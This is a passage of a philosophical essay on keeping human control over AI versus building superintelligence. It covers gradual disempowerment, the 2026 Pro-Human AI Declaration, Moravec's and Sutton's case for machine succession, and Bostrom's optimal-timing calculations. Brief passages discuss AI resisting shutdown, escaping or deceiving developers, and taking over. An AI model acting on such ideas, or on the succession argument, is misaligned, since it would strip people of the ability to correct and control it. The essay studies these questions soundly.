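Bertrand Guillaume thinks Jonas's position differs greatly from the precautionary principle, although many people credit Jonas with laying the principle's foundation. Officials who apply the precautionary principle take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more. The duty Jonas describes is absolute, the mere possibility of disaster triggers it, and he expected the uncertainty to remain. Taken literally, this would forbid any technology about which someone could tell a frightening story, so Jonas's rule needs the requirement Gardiner added to maximin, that the threat be realistic.

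Jonas also wondered whether a benign tyranny, or even a "noble lie" like Plato's, might be necessary to make people live within nature's limits. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily before someone forces them to. On a more literal reading, Jonas would take control away from most people to protect humanity's control over its future.

### Dependence before AI

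The worry about machines is much older than Jonas. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter called *Darwin among the Machines*. He observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and predicted that people would end up in the position of horses and dogs, well kept by their superiors. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. If readers thought this impossible, he wrote, that only proved their servitude had already begun. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that did destroy its machines. A writer in the novel estimates that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their tools and all knowledge of how to make them.

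Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant his argument. But he argued that machines need neither hostility nor intelligence to gain a hold on people, because each one is useful and people arrange their lives around it. The same argument applies to ploughs and sewage pumps, which we could not give up either, yet hardly anyone feels ruled by them. Dependence becomes subordination only when the machines also make the decisions.

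Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing. The action may be over by the time they see a reason to intervene, which would make their legal right to stop the machine useless. They should therefore be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. Wiener also compared the operator to a slave-owner who wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

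Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that users confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He accepted that a computer might make legal or psychiatric judgments and might sometimes get them right, but thought it would reach them on a basis that no human being should accept.

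Weizenbaum's objection therefore holds however accurate machines become. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. A supporter of Weizenbaum can answer that even if a computer had the same information, a defendant may want to be judged by someone who could also stand trial and who knows what losing ten years would mean. This argument is persuasive for sentencing but much less so for reading X-rays, where most patients would choose the more accurate reader. Weizenbaum also gave a reason that could stop applying as computers improve. He argued that nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet knew how to make them wise.

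Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop dangerous technologies at the research stage. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves, and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. He called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons.

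Joy also quoted, with discomfort, a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, in which people drift into such reliance on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. If that could happen, restricting use may come too late, which is a reason to restrict research. But a ban on research would prevent more good than a ban on use, because scientists usually cannot tell in advance which discoveries will lead to a weapon and which to a medicine.

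### Losing influence without a takeover

These writers described dependence but said little about why it should leave people powerless. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues supplied a mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that large institutions serve people, however imperfectly, for two reasons. People can vote, choose what to buy and complain. Institutions also need human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers, so they have to keep those people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. AI could reduce that need, and people's influence as voters, buyers and critics may then weaken too.

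Companies pay people because they need their labour, and people spend their wages on what they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages make up a smaller share of income and companies have less reason to produce what workers want to buy. An economy could keep growing while more of its output went to companies, governments and the AI systems themselves.

States also depend on people. A government that taxes wages benefits when its people are productive, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to those funded by oil revenue, whose rulers often have less need to bargain with their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

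The risk to culture is less obvious. People have always made and passed on songs, beliefs and customs, so a custom that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watch, and talked to each other with no human involved, ideas could spread because they held attention or suited other machines, even if they did people no good.

The three changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence laws and the news, and a public that gets its opinions from AI may not object. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying, because each company may replace expensive staff just to keep up with its competitors. A single company that does this is only delegating, since it could hire people again. When many companies do it, the result could be subordination, because a company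 or country that went back to human labour would fall behind the rest.

People could try to keep their influence by owning the machines or voting themselves a share of the proceeds, but ownership is a legal claim that a state has to enforce, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer need the claimants. Existing societies offer better counterexamples, in which institutions serve people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do no paid work and still receive pensions, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil. However, pensioners have votes and working children, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. The mechanism therefore seems to make disempowerment more likely but not certain, and good institutions might resist it.

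In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt, from accumulative risks, which build slowly. A superintelligent system's seizure of control would be decisive. In her accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and lost trust weaken society until it collapses. Gradual disempowerment also builds slowly but need not end in collapse. It could lead to a prosperous and stable world in which human wishes no longer make much difference.

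The two kinds of risk call for different safeguards. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities might prevent a decisive catastrophe, but it would do little about an accumulative one, because every model could pass its tests while the systems together left people with less and less influence.

### The demand for human control in 2026

Campaigners now make the argument in political terms. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a January meeting in New Orleans and appeared in March. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, wrote the preamble. The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, more than 900 other people and 313 organisations. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, David Krueger and Deger Turan, also signed.

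The declaration's first principle begins "Humanity must remain in control" and adds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The next calls for humans to have both the authority and the capacity to override AI, so a legal right without the practical ability would not be enough. Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and nobody could design them to resist shutdown or to improve themselves without human involvement. Other clauses address slower losses, stating that AI should not enfeeble its users or irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its own future.

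The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition is ordinary precaution, but the public one would apply even if every scientist were satisfied, so people could decline a safe superintelligence because they did not want it. It is less clear how binding these conditions are for the signatories, who agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which probably helped such different people to sign.

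The Future of Life Institute also paid for a survey as evidence of public support. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents chose between opposing statements, which the institute summarises as follows.

| Statement for control | Statement against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control; people decide what to delegate and can understand and stop the systems | AI should have more independence, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
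| AI serves people and does not replace them; humans stay in charge; power is not concentrated; children, relationships and privacy have protection; companies are accountable | AI moves fast; no heavy rules; safety comes mainly from engineering and testing; markets decide what works | 80% to 10% |

On a separate question, 69% of respondents supported and 9% opposed prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

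These gaps are much too large to be sampling error. The broad statement for control won 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. The wording is a bigger problem. The broad statement bundles human control with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, so a parent who cared only about children had a good reason to choose it. The opposing statement offers speed and light regulation, but no benefits such as cures or higher incomes. The poll is good evidence that American voters dislike the idea of uncontrolled AI, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to avoid it.

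Support has also come from inside the industry, in an essay that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published on 22 November 2026. He wrote it in response to a mathematician's claimed AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his central sentence: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Wang said superintelligence was arriving, and found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He wrote that the industry should instead give all humans more agency, which would probably mean leaving its "default path".

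Wang did not say what the other path was. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he also did not say whether Meta was on the default path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the essay but complained that it offered no solution. He thought the obvious one was to stop training new frontier models and negotiate an agreement with China. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, Wang defended Meta's record. He cited its months-long delay of its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of on AI that improves itself.

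Fithian has a point. If nobody could control a superintelligence, and a handover is unacceptable, it seems to follow that nobody should build one. Wang accepts both premises, or something close to them, but does not draw that conclusion. His statement is still evidence that some opponents of a handover neither distrust the technology nor expect it to fail.

### Autopilots and markets

We already let machines fly aircraft and let markets set the price of bread, and few people think this has made us less human. A critic can reasonably ask how AI is different.

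Pilots can disconnect autopilots, and airlines can stop using them, as long as pilots keep the skill to fly by hand, which long reliance on automation may weaken. Markets are a harder case because nobody chooses the price of bread, and a government that tried to abolish markets altogether would probably cause a famine. Still, governments can close a stock exchange, cap a price or break up a monopoly, and prices respond to what millions of people choose to buy and sell. Kulveit worries that AI would weaken this connection between markets and human choices.

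The objection succeeds against a careless version of the view, in which humans must direct every system that affects them. No individual has ever had such control, and most would not want it. Defenders have a stronger case if they claim only that people should always be able to act together to correct the systems they live under. Someone who thinks markets already fail this test can consistently worry about both markets and AI.

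### Bad human rulers

A more troubling reply is that human control has a terrible record. Humans have run slave plantations and death camps, and most people in history had no say in who governed them. For a prisoner in a labour camp, "human control" means control by the guards, and a machine that treated everyone fairly would be a great improvement.

Part of the case against handing control to machines is that nobody can be sure a machine would remain fair, and that bad human rulers are easier to remove. Tyrants grow old, and they need officials and soldiers who may desert them. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, in the *Mail & Guardian*, adds that conscience, social pressure, law and punishment restrain people, however imperfectly, but none applies directly to an autonomous AI.

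This answer depends on risk, however, and the argument was supposed to hold without it. If everyone knew that the machine would govern well, defenders would have to say that self-government is valuable in itself. Many people believe this about nations. People in a colony may want independence even if the foreign administration runs the railways better than their own politicians would. But people who are starving or in prison may reasonably care more about food or freedom than about who governs. Self-government seems to be a very important good that other goods can sometimes outweigh, which Jonas's absolute rule does not allow.

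The case against handing control to machines is stronger when the handover is permanent. People who kept the power to dismiss a machine government could have most of its benefits without giving up control for good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. A vote for permanent machine rule would go further, since it would also bind people not yet born.

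Human control is not enough if only a few humans hold it. In response to Wang, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed the idea that superintelligence was coming and said that the real risk was the "technofascists" who control the software, according to Common Dreams. Readers who doubt her forecast can still share her worry, because a dictator with machine police and machine workers would no longer need his subjects. The declaration's separate demand against concentrated power therefore supports its demand for human control.

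### Machines as heirs

Some writers welcome a handover. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's offspring. Parents do not usually resent children who surpass them, and Moravec thought people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), defended a similar view in his 2023 talk *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans enhanced by it. He gave four premises: no single authority or consensus governs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain the most resources and power over time. He suggested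 that people could choose to see AI systems as their children and be proud of them.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that anyone should welcome it. Death is also inevitable, but doctors still treat patients. People might also make the premise about authority false, since they have sometimes agreed to limit weapons without a world government.

If machines were conscious, wise and kind, refusing to let them inherit the world merely because they were not human could look like prejudice. This objection is a particular problem for Jonas, who valued humanity largely because only humans can bear responsibility. A machine that could bear it would seem to have the same claim to be valued. He could argue instead for protecting the essence of man, but he would then need another reason why that essence matters so much.

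The comparison with children is weak in other ways. Parents know that their children have feelings, but nobody knows whether an AI system has any. If it had none, humanity would have handed the world to something that could not enjoy it. Having a child also doesn't force other people to step aside, whereas a researcher who creates a successor to humanity decides for eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the plan.

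This shows that yielding to a successor would be wrong now, while nobody can tell what kind of mind would succeed us and hardly anyone has agreed to it, but not that it would always be wrong. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* goes further, opposing both legal personhood for AI and any design that would make a system deserve it, so that no machine would ever have a claim to succeed us. Moravec would call that a loss, and anyone who thinks machine minds could be valuable has some reason to agree with him.

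### What people may hand over

The argument allows many uses of AI. Software, however capable, can read scans, fly aircraft, propose new drugs, draft laws or balance a power grid, provided that people can still overrule it and could manage without it if they had to. Even a mediocre program may be unacceptable if nobody knows how to replace it.

The argument for precaution rules out any grant of power that people cannot take back, even to a system that has behaved perfectly. It also rules out building a system that could take control without permission. If Wang is right that nobody could control a vastly superior intelligence, this includes superintelligence, at least until someone shows how to control it. Finally, it rules out a long series of delegations that are each reasonable but together leave people with no way back. This last restriction is the hardest to apply, because there may never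 be one decision that people clearly should refuse.

A hospital could test how much it depends on its scan-reading software by switching it off for one day a month and seeing whether the staff can cope. If they can't, the hospital has already given up more control than it meant to. But the test is only worth running if the hospital keeps enough radiologists to pass it, and a competitor that dismisses its radiologists can charge patients less.

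## The case for building: what refusal would cost

The case for building superintelligence begins with the people whom refusing it would harm. A hospital that keeps radiologists it could replace has less money for its other patients, and refusing superintelligence would do the same kind of harm on a much larger scale. If such a system could have cured Alzheimer's disease, everyone who died of it after the refusal would have lost years of life. Nobody can name these people in advance, or prove afterwards that a machine would have saved them, so people debating risk can easily overlook them.

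### Permission by default

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, proposed the proactionary principle in the 2000s as a rival to the precautionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable to humanity, perhaps even critical. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should assess its risks from the available science rather than popular fears, count the opportunities the restriction would close off, and keep the restriction proportionate to the size and probability of the harm. His principle places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction, the reverse of the Wingspread Statement.

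More argued that people did not understand the most useful inventions when they were new, so a society that insisted on understanding them first would have gone without many. This is a good reason to tolerate some ignorance about a new kind of engine, which people can withdraw if it proves harmful, but a weaker one when the harm might be irreversible. Following More's call for proportion also requires an estimate of probability, which nobody has under Knightian uncertainty.

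The American policy analyst Adam Thierer turned a similar idea into advice for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear, through the courts, competition and public education. His model is the early commercial internet, which the United States left largely unregulated. He thinks that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes from ever happening. He accepts some prior restraint where someone makes a compelling case that the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, so his view leaves room for precaution about extinction, though he would ask for much better evidence of the threat than Gardiner does.

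Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin (2019) applied the argument to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that most new technologies do much more good than harm and act on specific problems when necessary. In their view, precautionary rules limit innovation and discourage people from using AI, which slows economic growth and social progress and makes a country less competitive.

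Suppose a law requires a person to review every automated loan decision. The review might protect some applicants from errors, but it would also make small loans less profitable, and a lender might stop offering them. Regulators can easily miss this harm because the people who never got a loan would not appear in any record of complaints. But companies can correct a bad lending program and might not be able to correct a superintelligence, so someone could accept this argument about lending and still refuse to build one.

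### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) extends the argument to superintelligence. This surprised many readers, because his earlier work had done much to make AI catastrophe a serious academic subject. He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette because a roulette player can stay safe by putting the gun down. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without it, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk adds up until he dies. The operation might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthier years.

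About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. He concludes that both building and refusing are dangerous. In answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This directly challenges the use of maximin, because refusal no longer secures a minimum that people can be content with.

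Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

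If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version includes the quality of life as well as its length. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after, launching is better when

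*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the highest risk worth taking under several assumptions:

| Years left after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 60-year row is more interesting because it does not depend on a cure for ageing. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk of extinction would be one in three, well above Scott Aaronson's limit of 2%.

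The limits are so high because, on this view, extinction amounts to eight billion early deaths, each of which takes only the 40 years that person had left. Bostrom notes that *x* could equally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 50% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of half of humanity. Most people would think the first much worse because it could leave nobody to rebuild, a concern that goes beyond the interests the formula counts. When a reader objected that nobody should accept a 97% risk, Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy and leaves out much that matters.

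### How long to wait

People can also build superintelligence later, when it may be safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes. The launch date that gives living people the longest expected lives is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or today if that number is negative.

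For example, suppose that the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime, which almost exactly cancels the gain. The best delay is about eight months. At an initial risk of 50%, a year's research removes five percentage points, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

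| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast safety research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research makes it pointless. The longest delays come in between.

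The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate, which gives people 40 more years on average, means that 2.5% of them die in the first year. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. At that lower rate, a year's delay in the example above would raise a living person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 80% to about 81%, and the best delay would be several years instead of eight months.

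The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years add almost nothing. Under Bostrom's equations, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to about 72%. Large improvements in quality of life can even make discounting a reason to launch sooner, because people who discount the future want the better life soon.

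Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This makes the best delays somewhat longer, but the model's best launch times can still carry very large risks. If the initial risk is 50% or more and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21%, even with a 3% discount rate. A patient might well accept those odds for an operation, but a launch would impose them on eight billion people.

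A more detailed version separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from any pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use its help. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. If the date can't be changed, the best plan is to pause for about four months once the system exists. If developers can speed up the work, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system now and release it 1.3 years later.

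He also models a developer who does not know the initial risk but can test the system as it becomes safer. Dangerous systems fail the tests more often, so the developer releases the system early after a run of passes and keeps working after repeated failures. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

"Swift to harbor" depends heavily on the assumption about when safety research goes fastest. If a system could escape or deceive its developers during the pause, building it quickly would bring the danger forward and leave no safe period for studying it. The strategy also requires a company that has just built the most valuable product in history to hold it back for months while its competitors catch up.

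### Who would want to hurry

People who expect to die soon have less time to wait for a safer launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should therefore usually prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier still.

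One objection is that someone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, so further years matter much less. On this view the young have the most at stake, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70, and the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom thinks the intuition comes largely from the illness and loneliness that now accompany old age, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

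This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents and might accept a less safe launch date for their sake, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. But an early launch puts everyone at risk, including grandchildren who could have waited for a safer one. A child who dies at five loses more than a grandmother who dies at 85, and many grandmothers would readily agree.

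### Future generations

The assumption that matters most is that only people who exist now count. In the surgery example, a failed operation kills one patient, but a failed launch would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström finds this omission especially striking because Bostrom's earlier papers emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

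A single extra term shows how much this matters. The calculation is the present author's arithmetic and does not appear in Bostrom's paper. Let *V* be the value of humanity's continuation after the present generation, measured in years of life per living person. If humanity lasts without superintelligence, refusing it is worth 40 + *V*. Launching it is worth (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *V*), because extinction would destroy the later generations as well. Launching is then better only when

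*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *V*).

| Value of later generations (*V*) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 150 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% |

If the population stayed at its present size for a million years and each future life counted as much as a present one, *V* would be 1,000,000. Someone who gave future people a hundredth of that weight would still have a *V* of 10,000 and could accept a risk of up to 12%. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk at *V* = 10,000 would be 0.2%.

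People disagree about whether most of us care even that much. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most people care mainly about those already alive. He pointed to falling birth rates, weak climate policy, and a survey in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another commenter replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people now alive stayed happy.

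Both could be right. People may care much more about their own parents than about a stranger in the year 5000, and still want there to be people in the year 5000. Even a weak desire for this changes the answer if it extends to a very long future. But someone who cares about their grandchildren and nobody later has a *V* of perhaps 150, and should still accept an 88% risk under Bostrom's other assumptions.

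The extended formula has its own bias, because it treats humanity's future as secure if people refuse superintelligence. Suppose there is a 10% chance of some other existential catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent. At *V* = 1,000,000, the highest acceptable risk from AI then rises from 0.14% to about 10%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is about 1.1%. For people who care a lot about future generations, the result depends mainly on how the danger from AI compares with the other dangers it would remove, and hardly at all on the lives saved by better medicine.

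Binder took this approach earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. In the model, waiting is better as long as another year of safety research adds more to humanity's chance of survival than a year of other dangers takes away. Binder was surprised by how easily launching at a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks, which is worrying if such people run the AI companies.

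*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* gives another reason to question the value assigned to *V*. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that killed everyone might build their own. If their lives were worth living, a utilitarian would have to count them. The value lost to extinction, *V*, could then be much smaller, but only if the machines had experiences of value. Jonas would reject the argument anyway, because he thought that humanity itself must continue.

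### Consent and the charge of evasion

Häggström's other main complaint, as in his taxi example, is that nobody asks the people at risk for their consent. He says that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that people would agree, and expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that he may be right about the United States.

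Refusal also raises a problem of consent. A healthy majority could vote to ban a technology that a dying minority desperately wants, and the minority would suffer most of the harm. But a later vote could lift the ban, though too late for those who had already died, while extinction is irreversible. This is a good reason to require broader agreement to launch the technology than to delay it.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised related objections in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a calculation of healthy years leaves out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now, and left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate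 analysis, which he has not yet written.

A second commenter pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a faint hope of immortality. Suppose that people in 1300 had 25 years left on average, and an alchemist offered them a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. It would have raised their life expectancy from 25 years to 70. By this reasoning, they should have drunk it, but if they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

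Bostrom answers that the person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible morality. In the discussion, he said he would not call it the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. The paper says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because badly run pauses could themselves do harm. He sees value in working out what each moral view implies before combining them, which is ordinary practice in philosophy.

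Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for going faster, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison and mentions the person-affecting view only in its second sentence.

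The criticism of Bostrom's presentation is fair, but it does not refute his calculation. "If you count only living people, superintelligence is like surgery" would have been a more accurate opening. Many supporters of AI do argue from the lives it could save among people now alive, and Bostrom has shown what that argument implies when followed consistently. Some of these supporters may see a 21% risk of extinction as a reason to doubt the argument.

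### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied the same conflict in terms of income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off and living on what it has gained. For simplicity, Jones assumes no other source of growth.

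The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of everything at risk, so it is worth having until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How quickly people reach that point depends on how fast extra money loses its appeal:

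| How the appeal of extra money declines | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction | 40 | about 55-fold | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, but the two lead to very different policies. Under the first, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become extremely rich. Under the second, it should stop after less than five years. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never start under either assumption. At that risk, it should stop once a year of life is worth five years of consumption, and a year of life is already worth more than that.

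Money alone is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction, unless people want more of it almost as strongly once they are rich. Longer life is a better reason, and Bostrom notes that the total risk worth taking in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates. A person with three houses may not care much about a fourth, but will probably still want another ten healthy years. That person would be weighing those years against the years that extinction would take away.

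### Medicine without superintelligence

The medical argument is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to get the medicine. Bostrom acknowledges that less general AI, or research without AI, might produce treatments for ageing. His example is a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to survive a 50-year wait for safe superintelligence, which would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models the progress of AI safety in detail.

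Someone who refuses superintelligence can still use more limited AI in medicine, so she loses only what superintelligence would achieve beyond that. For a 30-year-old, that loss might be fairly small, since medicine has decades to improve before she needs it. A patient with months to live would lose much more, because drugs designed by any kind of AI usually have to pass years of trials, and only an extraordinary advance could arrive in time.

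## The objection that precaution is vague or contradicts itself

Long drug trials are a precaution. They protect patients from harmful drugs, but other patients die before a good drug reaches them, so it isn't obvious whether longer or shorter trials are more cautious. Critics think cases like this expose a fault in the precautionary principle. Some call it too vague to guide a regulator. Others argue that it forbids everything the regulator could do, or that it conflicts with basic rules of rational choice. People often treat these complaints as one, although a rule has to say something definite before it can contradict itself. Turner and Hartzell describe a trade-off in which making the principle more precise also makes it more vulnerable to decisive objections.

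### Two officials and one text

The philosopher Per Sandin listed nineteen formulations of the principle in 1999. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a simpler scheme of four types from another law professor, Richard Stewart. The last column of the table applies each type to the release of a new AI model.

| Type | Rule | Possible meaning for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
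| Non-preclusion | Scientific uncertainty must not stop regulators from acting on a risk of substantial harm | Regulators may act, but need not |
| Margin of safety | Activities must stay below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A cap on the model's abilities, below the level that worries researchers |
| Best available technology | An activity that might cause substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | Release with the best known safeguards |
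| Prohibition | Nobody may carry out such an activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | No release |

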